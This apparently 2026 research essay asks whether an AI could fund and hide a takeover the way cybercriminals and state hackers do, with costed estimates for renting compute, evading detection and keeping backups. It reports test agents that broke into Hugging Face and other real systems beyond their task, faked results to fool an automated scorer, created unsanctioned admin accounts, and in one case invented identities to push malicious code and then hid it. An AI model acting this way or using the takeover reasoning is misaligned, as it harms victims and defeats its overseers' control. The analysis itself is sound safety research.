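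| Reserving capacity for months ahead | The seller wants an established company, a credit check and proof that the sale respects export rules |
| Buying graphics cards from shops | People must receive, install and maintain them |
| Ordering data-centre chips from a reseller | A large payment in advance, some vetting, and a building with enough power |
| Using stolen cloud accounts | The provider or the real customer may notice and end the access at once |
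| Running on a network of infected home computers | The machines are slow and all different, and the idea remains mostly theoretical |

The researchers expected hourly rental and stolen accounts to be the easiest ways for an AI to get computing power. An AI that owned its chips would be much harder to shut down, because no supplier could disconnect it. But the people who installed the machines could steal them, talk to the police, or threaten to turn them off unless the AI paid more.

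The Bybit money would go a long way at ordinary rental prices. If a high-end AI chip rents for p dollars an hour, and a year has 8,760 hours, a sum M rents

M / (8,760 × p)

chips for a year. At $3 an hour, an assumed price because rates vary with the chip and the contract, one chip costs $26,280 a year. The $1.5 billion would then rent about 57,000 chips. At $2 it would rent about 86,000, and at $5 about 34,000. Even the lowest of these is a serious amount of computing power, though small beside what the largest AI companies buy.

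The AI would not have the whole $1.5 billion to spend. If investigators froze 5 per cent and launderers kept a fifth of the rest, which is again an assumption, it would have $1.14 billion, enough to rent about 43,000 chips for a year at $3 an hour each.

Finding sellers would be harder. One provider that lets AI agents pay for their own computation in stablecoins claims to have hundreds of high-end chips for rent. If that means 500, an AI could rent all of them for a year for $13 million, less than 1 per cent of the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit. Other markets also accept cryptocurrency, and they may grow quickly. For now, though, the AI would have to spend the rest of its money with providers that ask customers to identify themselves.

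Stolen coins are also worth less to a seller than other coins. After the Binance theft, the FBI published 628 cryptocurrency addresses and asked businesses to block transactions linked to them. A seller of compute who accepts such coins may find that no exchange will take them, so only reckless sellers will accept them, and they will charge more. An AI could wait for the attention to fade, but it would have to pay for its servers in the meantime. Condon (2026) reports in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* that Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expected the laundering of the Binance money to take months.

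Even an AI with plenty of spendable money could lose its compute. Suppose that it rents through many accounts, that each account lasts 20 days on average before the supplier closes it, and that a replacement takes 5 days to arrange. On average, the share of its accounts in operation is

20 / (20 + 5) = 80%

If suppliers learn to close the accounts after 2 days, the share falls to 2 / (2 + 5), or 29 per cent. The AI still has as much money as before but can do only about a third of the work. A human criminal who buys a house or a car, by contrast, can keep using it until a court takes it away.

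### Running on other people's machines

An AI that needs compute might do better to take it directly than to steal money to buy it. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers at the security company Symantec described an agent built along these lines. Its designers meant it to carry out up to 100,000 malicious actions without asking a human for approval. It would do its reasoning on strangers' AI services, and the strangers would pay for it.

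The researchers found the agent through a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses between its launch and the publication of their report. Not all of these requests came from this agent. In the summer of 2026, the decoy captured the agent's full instructions, which listed about 74 tools. These included tools for searching the internet for targets, breaking into websites, stealing passwords and databases, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

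The honeypot didn't run the tools, so the instructions show what the designers intended but not how well the agent works. Humans set the agent's goal. It is a criminal's tool, like the agents that GTG-1002 used for espionage, and it isn't known to have kept anything for itself.

Stealing AI services would help an agent without an owner. Inference accounts for $720 of the $1,200 monthly bill estimated for such an agent. If it stole its inference and its other costs stayed the same, it would need only $480 a month, or $16 a day instead of $40, for as long as the access lasted.

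Access to a stranger's AI service doesn't let an AI run copies of its own model, because the service runs whatever model its owner has installed. An agent made of written instructions and tools can pass its work to that model, as the Symantec agent was meant to do. An AI whose aims came from its own training would be relying on a different model, which might do the work badly, refuse it, or pursue other aims. To run more copies of itself, the AI would need machines where it could load its own weights.

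The mining software uses a computer's processing power to earn cryptocurrency, so the criminals who built this agent planned to steal compute and turn it into money. A resource-seeking AI could keep the compute. If it could use most of what it stole, it might gain more from the same break-ins than human criminals, who lose part of the value at each step between a victim's computer and their own bank accounts.

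However, ordinary computers that mine cryptocurrency are of little use for running a large AI model, and the owners of expensive AI chips have good reason to monitor how they are used.

### A thief with a country

One objection to the whole comparison is that North Korea's hackers had a state's backing from the start. The Block's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2 billion from Binance hack* (2026) cites the Justice Department's description of them as military hackers, and TRM Labs goes further, treating the group and the state as the same thing. The state trains them, pays them while they prepare, and doesn't extradite them. Long before it stole cryptocurrency, it forged American banknotes and smuggled drugs and cigarettes, so it had decades of experience moving illicit money abroad.

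The 2024 figures suggest that this support makes a difference. According to TRM Labs, North Korea took about 35 per cent of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year, and its attacks were nearly five times as large as other thieves'. But if that 35 per cent was $0.8 billion, the other thieves took about $1.5 billion. Thieves without North Korea's backing can therefore steal a great deal, though usually in smaller amounts, and a fifth of the Bybit theft is probably a better benchmark for a newcomer than the full sum.

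An AI wouldn't need everything the state supplies. Its developer would already have paid for its training, so even an AI with no money would start with skills that a government might spend years teaching a recruit. It could also fund a long operation. In another North Korean campaign, which stole more than $400 million over 18 months, some thefts came more than a year after the hackers first got into a victim's computer. A state can pay salaries for that long. An AI agent would have to raise a year's running costs in advance, but they would be trivial compared with the possible reward.

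An AI would find it much harder to replace the launderers and the safe territory. TRM Labs suspected that the Bybit money was laundered so quickly because either North Korea had expanded its laundering operation or underground financial networks, particularly in China, could absorb more money than before. An AI might hire the same networks, but they could keep its money without fearing retaliation from a government.

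Private criminals often depend on a state as well. The NCA said that Yakubets would be arrested and extradited if he ever left Russia, so he was safe as long as he stayed there. An AI's copies would also run on machines in some country, and the government there could have them switched off. North Korea protects its hackers because they bring it money. An AI could try to make the same bargain by offering a government a share of its takings, but that government's police and soldiers would be able to enter its data centre.

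## DarkSide after Colonial Pipeline: how fear of detection limits crime

DarkSide was a ransomware group that operated from September 2020 until May 2021, probably from Russia. On 7 May 2021 it attacked Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline supplied about 45 per cent of the fuel on the American East Coast. The pipeline was shut for six days and drivers ran short of petrol. A week after the attack, DarkSide announced that it was closing. Unlike North Korea's hackers, whose own government protects them, DarkSide apparently could not ignore angry foreign governments. The case helps show what criminals fear when an attack draws too much attention, and which of those fears an AI would share.

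### A week in May

The attackers reached only Colonial's business computers, and the company said it had shut the pipeline as a precaution (Krebs on Security, 2021). Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, for a tool to unlock its data. According to Heimdal Security, the tool was so slow that Colonial restored its systems from backups. After the uproar, DarkSide said it had no interest in politics and would examine its targets more carefully.

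DarkSide needed affiliates to carry out attacks, and ransomware groups recruited many of their affiliates through criminal forums. On 13 May the administrator of XSS, a popular Russian-language forum, banned ransomware business from the site, complaining of "too much publicity". Two other large forums, Exploit and RAID, did the same soon afterwards, according to The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads*.

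Krebs on Security (2021) reported that DarkSide told its affiliates on 14 May that it had lost its servers and money. It promised to release unlocking tools for every victim that had not yet paid, giving up the ransoms it might have collected from them. Two rival groups, REvil and Avaddon, stopped advertising and said they would not attack hospitals, schools or governments. Two smaller groups, Ako and Everest, appeared to shut down. They had fewer established affiliates and so could not easily operate without the criminal forums.

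On 7 June American investigators seized 63.7 bitcoin, or 85 per cent of the ransom. They had followed the payment through bitcoin's public ledger to an address whose private key the FBI held, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*. Because the price of bitcoin had fallen, the seized coins were worth $2.3 million, about half of what Colonial had paid in dollars. The tracing company Elliptic believed that 85 per cent was the affiliate's share, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). If so, the affiliate lost everything he had made from the attack, and the seizure did not include DarkSide's own share of about 11 bitcoin.

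DarkSide's account of its losses may be false. Zero Day's *Darkside Retreats to the Dark* reports that someone emptied a DarkSide wallet holding $5 million on 13 May, and that the group might have done this itself to avoid paying its affiliates. CyberScoop's *Russian cybercrime forum XSS claims to ban ransomware following Colonial Pipeline hack* warns that ransomware groups often make self-serving public statements. But three forums and several rival groups also changed their behaviour within days, and they could not all have been covering up the same theft.

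### Back under new names

In July 2021 a group called BlackMatter appeared, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA called a possible rebrand of DarkSide. According to CISA's *BlackMatter Ransomware*, the group demanded ransoms of between $80,000 and $15 million, and its victims included several US critical infrastructure providers. If the same people were behind both groups, they had not become much more careful about their targets.

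BlackMatter announced on 1 November that it was closing, blaming pressure from the authorities and the absence of part of its team. *Reduced Threat Posed by BlackMatter*, a note from the US health department, reports that BlackMatter's existing victims were then moved to the negotiation site of LockBit, a competitor. BlackCat appeared the same month. The FBI's *BlackCat/ALPHV Ransomware Indicators of Compromise* linked many of BlackCat's developers and money launderers to DarkSide and BlackMatter. By September 2023, BlackCat had carried out more than 1,000 attacks and received over $300 million in ransoms, according to FBI figures cited by NetSec.News.

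In the three years from DarkSide's start to that count, the only clear gap was about two months between DarkSide and BlackMatter, or roughly 6 per cent of the time. Some members may have retired, and the links between the groups are investigators' judgements, so this isn't a complete account of the closures' effects. It does suggest that fear of detection was much more likely to make the people behind a brand drop it than to make them quit crime.

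### Four things to fear

DarkSide's members could fear arrest, the seizure of their money and servers, the loss of their partners, and retaliation by a state. An AI would not share these fears equally:

| Fear | What happened after Colonial | How far it applies to an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest | Russia detained a suspect eight months later | Applies only to the AI's human helpers |
| Seizure | The affiliate lost 63.7 bitcoin, and DarkSide said it had lost its servers | Applies fully |
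| Loss of partners | Three forums banned ransomware advertising | Applies to launderers and sellers of compute, less to hackers |
| Retaliation by a state | The American president hinted at action against ransomware groups | Applies, and may be stronger |

DarkSide's hackers probably weren't very worried about arrest in May 2021. The Record's *BlackMatter ransomware says its shutting down due to pressure from local authorities* (2021) quotes Jeff Moss, the founder of two hacking conferences, as saying that police often knew who ransomware operators were but couldn't reach them in Russia. That protection depended on the Russian government's goodwill. In June, the United States and Russia set up a ransomware expert group, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia arrests hacker in US Colonial Pipeline cyberattack*. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested several hackers,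 and an American official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack, according to DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* (2022). So American retaliation threatened the hackers partly because it could change how their own government treated them.

Losing partners was a more immediate problem. Criminal forums ask ransomware groups for a deposit, as a rough substitute for a court. *A second Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* (2021) describes a claim against DarkSide after it closed. The forum's administrator began paying compensation from the deposit and asked anyone else with a claim to come forward. A group that doesn't pay its partners may struggle to recruit under the same name. Partners can also disappear. BitMix, which DarkSide, REvil and Avaddon used to disguise the origin of their cryptocurrency, apparently stopped working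 at about the same time.

An AI whose copies could break into networks themselves would hardly need affiliates. But it would still need somebody to launder its money, and launderers who abandon a notorious ransomware group might also abandon a client they suspected of being an AI.

### Hackers who wanted an audience

Some criminals seem to care much less about staying hidden. Scattered Spider is a loose group of English-speaking hackers who steal data and demand money for it. American prosecutors accuse one of them, Thalha Jubair, of taking part in a scheme with at least 120 break-ins and at least $115 million in ransoms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) dates the alleged scheme from May 2022 to September 2025. A court has not yet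 tested these allegations.

Jubair has also admitted attacking Transport for London (TfL), the city's public transport authority. In 2024 Jubair, then 18, and Owen Flowers, then 17, spent four days inside its systems. They worked up to 16 hours a day, Jubair from his parents' flat and Flowers from his grandmother's home. Geo News' *'Scattered Spider' hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack* (2026) reports that Jubair streamed the hack live to Flowers and investigators found the video on Flowers's laptop. A careful criminal would not have made that recording, which became key evidence against them both.

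The attack cost TfL £29 million, and all 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person, according to The Hacker News' *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Get 5.5 Years Each* (2026). Prosecutors could not establish what the pair had meant to do with their access. In July 2026 a judge accepted that "selfish bravado" was their main motive and sentenced each to five and a half years in prison. Britain's National Crime Agency said the investigation had severely disrupted Scattered Spider.

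These conspicuous hackers did not obviously earn more than the groups that hid. They allegedly made $115 million over 40 months, or about $2.9 million a month, while BlackCat made $300 million over 22 months, or about $13.6 million a month. BlackCat had many more attackers and professional software, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of boldness itself. But it counts against the idea that a criminal who stops worrying about attention will automatically earn much more.

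The threat of punishment also did little to deter the two men. Jubair was convicted in 2023 of hacking and blackmailing the chipmaker Nvidia as part of Lapsus$, another attention-seeking group, and attacked TfL the following year. Police arrested Flowers while he was attacking two American health care organisations. The arrest stopped those attacks because it took him away from his computer, but he went on attempting hacks from prison.

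### When an attack is worth the risk

A simple rule can express the difference between these criminals. An attack is worth attempting when

p × G > d × L

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G the gain if it does, d the chance that investigators find the attacker, and L what the attacker then loses. The victim of a ransomware attack always learns of the crime, because the criminal has to ask for the money. Detection here therefore means finding out who, or what, is responsible.

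The following figures are invented. All three attackers have the same 30 per cent chance of obtaining $1 million, so each expects to gain $300,000:

| | Human criminal | AI with expendable copies | AI whose copies would all be exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gain, p × G | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance of detection, d | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Loss if detected, L | $4 million | $10,000 | $100 million |
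| Expected loss, d × L | $200,000 | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Decision | Attack | Attack | Hold back |

The human values staying out of prison and keeping his savings at $4 million. He would attack an ordinary company at these odds. If the victim were a pipeline and public outcry raised his chance of detection to 20 per cent, his expected loss would be $800,000 and he should not attack.

If the AI with expendable copies is detected, it loses one copy, a few accounts and the work in progress. An attack is worthwhile for it even if it is certain to be found, since the $10,000 loss is far less than the $300,000 gain. If the AI in the last column is detected even once, investigators learn how to recognise every copy, and companies and governments then search for the rest. An attack is worthwhile for this AI only if the chance of detection is below 0.3 per cent, even though it can't go to prison.

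Which column is more realistic depends on whether finding one copy helps defenders find the others. The policy researchers who defined the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent in March 2026 thought that avoiding shutdown would probably matter more to such an agent than avoiding detection. They expected it to treat stolen accounts as expendable and replace the ones it lost. It might accept detection to achieve an important objective if it could hide again afterwards. Losing every copy would end its plans, so it would do almost anything to prevent that.

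To shut down such an agent, defenders would have to distinguish its activity from lawful AI work, trace it to particular machines, and act before it copied itself to others. The files for a large model can exceed a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second. The researchers therefore thought an agent would do better to place backups in advance than to start copying itself once it was found.

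More backups make it harder for defenders to destroy every copy of an AI, but they also make it more likely that defenders will find one. Defenders could then study that copy to learn how to recognise the others and to look for weaknesses that all the copies share. If an AI hid 20 backups and each had a 1 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the chance that defenders would find at least one that year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent.

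### Punishment and denial

Governments can discourage crime through deterrence by punishment, which threatens a loss afterwards and so raises L in the rule. They can also use denial, which lowers p or G and so makes the crime less likely to be profitable.

The main punishment for cybercrime is prison, and courts can imprison an AI's human partners but not the AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple US Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* describes how three American cybersecurity workers used BlackCat's software to extort about $1.2 million from one victim and split their 80 per cent share. Courts could sentence American affiliates like them much more easily than BlackCat's administrators abroad. An AI that used human affiliates would have to pay them for that risk.

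Denial would affect an AI as much as a human. The security company Emsisoft secretly developed a tool that unlocked files encrypted by BlackMatter and gave it to victims, so they didn't need to pay for their data. The FBI later helped about 500 of BlackCat's victims recover their files, which saved them almost $68 million in ransoms. BlackCat received $300 million, so it lost about 18 per cent of what it might otherwise have collected, despite its skill at breaking into networks.

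TfL stopped its attackers by taking its own network offline. That would also have stopped an AI, though an AI might have done more damage before anybody noticed. CISA's advice against BlackMatter was mostly ordinary measures, such as offline backups and a second proof of identity at login. Each makes a profitable attack less likely, whoever the attacker is. Closing the accounts that receive stolen money also lowers G for any attacker.

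Deleting copies of an AI is mainly denial, because a deleted copy can't attack anyone. It is also a punishment if the AI wants that copy to continue or needs it to reach a goal. A threat to delete copies might make the AI in the table's last column give up an attack, but it would hardly influence the AI in the middle column.

### The price of staying hidden

An AI that wanted to take over would have reasons to be more cautious than a criminal. A criminal who has made enough money can stop, and he keeps the benefit even if the police break up his group the next year. The AI would get most of the benefit only after taking over, so it would have to keep operating until then. It might also face a much stronger response. Governments have tolerated a great deal of ransomware, but a government that discovered an AI stealing money to gain power might ask every large cloud provider to look for it.

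The loss from detection is roughly the value the AI puts on reaching its goal multiplied by its chance of getting there undetected. If it would accept $10 billion in place of success and has a 1 per cent chance, it stands to lose $100 million, the figure in the last column of the table. If its chance is one in 100,000, it stands to lose only $100,000, so it should attempt the $300,000 attack even if detection is certain. An AI that its developer is about to replace, or that expects to fail anyway, may therefore act more boldly than one with good prospects. Investigators would probably catch the bolder AIs first, so early cases could mislead them about how cautious a more capable AI would be.

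Caution slows the growth on which the takeover argument depends. Suppose that an AI wants at least a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden through N attacks, each with the same chance d of exposing it. It needs

(1 − d)^N ≥ 0.9

If d is 1 per cent, the AI can make only 10 attacks. At an expected $300,000 each, they bring in $3 million, enough to rent about 114 high-end chips for a year at $3 per chip per hour. If it reduces d to 0.1 per cent, it can make 105 attacks and rent about 1,200 chips. The Bybit money would have rented about 57,000 chips for a year at the same price.

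An AI that can make only a few attacks should choose rich victims. But large thefts attract determined investigators, as the Bybit theft did. The AI would have to decide whether one such theft was worth more than many small ones that nobody investigated very hard.

It would also have to work more slowly between attacks. To avoid attention from a cloud provider, it might use less computing power than it could and run only when the real customer is normally busy. Suppose that these precautions and the attacks it passes up reduce its yearly return from 50 to 10 per cent. If it reinvests everything, its capital grows to 2.6 times its original size in ten years instead of 58 times. A human criminal who earns 50 per cent and spends four-fifths of his profit on cars and parties would increase his capital at the same rate, so the AI's thrift would give it no advantage over him.

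### What restraint hides

Because criminals hold back for fear of detection, their earnings may understate what they could have taken. DarkSide gave up ransoms from every victim that had not yet paid, and other groups promised to avoid whole categories of target. Nobody can tell from published ransom payments how much these groups would have earned without that fear.

An AI could use only part of this hidden capacity. It could take the opportunities that people pass up only because they fear prison, but it would still have to consider the risk that investigators would seize its money, launderers would refuse its business, or a large attack would provoke a search for it.

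DarkSide helps separate the fear of detection from the fear of prison, because its members had little reason to expect prison while Russia tolerated them. They still closed the group within a week of the Colonial Pipeline attack. Groups in a similar position made much of the largest ransomware income, so those earnings already reflect what people do when punishment is unlikely. Having an AI's immunity from prison would change the behavior of a group like DarkSide less than that of two teenagers in England, whom the police could arrest at home.

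## The Hugging Face intrusion: what AI agents did outside their instructions

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this or chosen Hugging Face as a target, whereas human operators chose the targets for the agents that GTG-1002 used for espionage. The intrusion is therefore the best direct evidence of what AI agents do when they go beyond their instructions. For the takeover argument, it matters whether the agents wanted resources for their own sake and whether they ended up with any.

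OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The tasks came from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to see what they were capable of. It intended each agent to work alone.

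The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents at work, and began leaving them messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

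The agents found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. They then ran their own commands on 41 of the systems that process the company's datasets, and obtained internal credentials, a limited amount of private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The legal news site Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected AI developers of staging such incidents to show off their products, but the timing makes that hard to believe here.

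### What the agents wanted

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers so they could pass the test. METR later found that this was only part of the explanation, because the agents already had a way to get the answers. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents had found a universal cheat within four hours by working out how ExploitGym generated its flags.

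The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records of earlier tests, or other clues, that would show how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had obtained their flags, so they could have passed by handing them in.

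METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have more than one motive:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learn about the scorer, or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever was there | 44 |
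| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials come closest to resource-seeking in these figures, but most of them seem to have done so as a means to something else. When METR had the AI identify each agent's main motive, about 60 per cent aimed to understand the scorer, about 30 per cent aimed to get solutions or records, and only about 10 per cent had any of the other motives in the table.

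These numbers are tentative, because METR had no time to check the classifications closely and relied on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, so it may have described the agents' motives as more reasonable than they were.

Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but hoped to find something interesting and share it. The first agent to run its own commands at Hugging Face, which then coordinated much of the attack, reasoned that it had a large budget and "can help broader ecosystem". An agent that takes whatever might be useful to somebody will collect more than its task requires.

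### A workforce that organised itself

OpenAI's agents organised themselves within days, whereas Conti needed a personnel department, managers and fines to keep its staff working together. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. Others took charge of particular projects and recruited more agents. The agents developed signals for claiming a task, asking others to wait, or forbidding a plan.

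The agents also communicated far more than Conti did. Not counting files, they posted about 63,000 messages in five days (more than 12,000 a day), while Conti's leaked logs contain roughly 260 a day. But they still duplicated each other's work, overwrote shared files and once posted under another agent's name by mistake. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

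The agents were very willing to help each other. Some ran experiments that would probably end their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen a flag and so expected to fail. One of these agents concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," which is how an AI with expendable copies or poor prospects should reason.

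The intrusion gives some support to the idea that an AI's copies would be less likely than Conti's staff to betray one another. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. An agent that saw the problem carried on, reasoning that its task was impossible and "peers doing it".

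We can't assume that other AIs would cooperate as readily. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate. The agents also had nothing to divide, unlike Conti's affiliates, who argued over money. One agent could pass its test without taking anything from another.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the message board grew because more of them found it, not because they created new ones. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply, and the agents could not launch replacements.

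### Stolen names and invented ones

Several agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI has not observed any that succeeded. The agents used existing users' credentials instead. To request access to a restricted dataset, one agent chose a stolen credential whose account looked well established, because the request was then more likely to be approved. Thieves gain much the same advantage by moving money through a mule's bank account.

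Another agent found a way to send email and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It first asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access), and the agent that proposed it dropped it. The agent that objected had found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others, so it was more restrained about deceiving a person than about breaking into a company.

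Agents in a British test did try to deceive people. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The challenge took place on simulated networks, but AISI had allowed the agents to use the real internet and had switched off the developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs:

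| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The shares are a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

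In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited what it had posted to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

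These cases suggest that an AI can steal or invent online identities fairly easily, but that people may still not trust those identities. They provide little evidence about whether an AI could meet harder requirements, because no agent had to persuade a bank to open an account or find a person to sign a contract.

### Whom they hid from

DarkSide's members feared losing their money and their partners, while OpenAI's agents mostly tried to avoid a bad score. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their own work, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked results. The faked results METR found were small tests of the technique. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely discussed hiding from people.

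In one exception, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a bland and misleading description. METR also warns that more skilful deception could have escaped its search. Still, the agents discussed their plans at length on a board that their developer could read, which would be odd if they were worried about human investigators.

The agent in AISI's test concealed who it was and what its code did because it needed a human maintainer to accept the code. In both incidents, the agents directed most of their deception at whatever was blocking the task. An AI with a long-term plan that humans would want to stop would have a reason to hide from humans all the time, and neither incident shows how well it could do that.

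### What they gained and what they kept

The two incidents compare as follows:

| | OpenAI's agents | AISI's test agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apparent motive | Learn how to satisfy the scorer | Solve the hacking challenge |
| Labour | About 700 agents in the attack | Mostly one agent, with some help from others |
| Identities | Real users' stolen credentials | Several invented people |
| Secrecy | Mainly from the automated scorer | From people reviewing the code |
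| Money gained | None reported | None reported |
| Compute or access gained | Control of 41 Hugging Face systems and some space on a cloud service | No lasting access to a target reported |
| What lasted | Some keys that later agents found | Accounts that later agents used |

OpenAI's agents were very good at finding ways in, but they never tried to collect a payment. The intrusion therefore provides no evidence about payment or cash-out, the stages that limited the spam pharmacies and the password thieves.

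The agents did take some computing power. Besides the systems at Hugging Face, they took over space that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used it to reach the internet and prepare the attack. They used these machines to run commands and move data, but their reasoning still depended on OpenAI's chips. The agent found by Symantec was different, because its designers meant it to run on strangers' AI services.

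OpenAI's support was worth a good deal of money. If 1,200 agents each ran for two days, at the cheap rate of a dollar an hour, their inference would cost

1,200 × 48 × $1 = $57,600

At $10 an hour, it would cost $576,000. An AI starting with nothing would have to raise that money before its agents stole anything. Truth Terminal's $50,000 gift would not have covered even the lower cost.

The agents' access lasted longer than their runs. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that an earlier group of agents had used for messages, erasing everything on it. By 8 July, new agents had built another message board. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

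So access could build up from one group of agents to the next without any agent planning it, as long as one left something useful where another would look. This accumulation was small, and the company that owned the computers could still intervene. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked away the files needed to run them.

At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and a malicious software package from one of them ran on 15 systems. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Evidently, agents from more than one developer will break into real systems without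 instructions to do so. But Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's and those that AISI tested, were working for people who supplied their compute, so none of them started without resources.

### Resource-seeking or overreach

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face intrusion "a major warning shot". The agents' behavior gives good reason to treat it as an early sign of resource-seeking. They collected credentials, servers and administrator rights that nobody had offered them. Some worked to make the whole group more capable even though this didn't raise their own scores. An AI can gather power without valuing it, because credentials and computers are useful for almost any goal.

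The other interpretation is that the agents overreached in pursuit of a task and had no wider ambition. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and AISI concluded that its agent acted to solve the challenge it had been set. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent that had sent out many assignments seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once other agents found no connection to the programs it was trying to replace, although its run ended soon afterwards. The tests also made overreach more likely, because they asked the agents to hack, removed the usual filters and, in many cases, set a task that nobody could complete honestly.

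Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. Some of AISI's agents also had faulty instructions, which led them to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But in other runs, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering, and it can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

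Most of what the agents did fits both interpretations, so it should not move anyone far towards either. A standard rule of probability shows why. If E is a piece of evidence, then

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | resource-seeking) / P(E | overreach)

Taking money it has no use for after finishing a task would clearly be better evidence that an agent is resource-seeking than stealing credentials when the task is impossible. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that a resource-seeking agent with an impossible task would steal credentials 90 per cent of the time, and an agent trying only to pass would do so 75 per cent of the time. Seeing the theft would multiply the odds that the agent is resource-seeking by only 1.2. If a resource-seeking agent that had finished its task would take the money 60 per cent of the time, and the other kind 3 per cent, seeing an agent take it would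 multiply the odds by 20.

Researchers could look for such evidence in a closed simulation. They could give the same agents tasks that can be solved honestly and count how often the agents still collect credentials. They could leave money or spare computers within reach after a task ended. They could also lower an agent's score for collecting resources, which should stop an agent that cares only about its score. It would be especially strong evidence if agents stored resources for later or set up copies of themselves that no current task required.

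METR could not answer the question for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. METR also had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how those motives arose, ideally with independent researchers.

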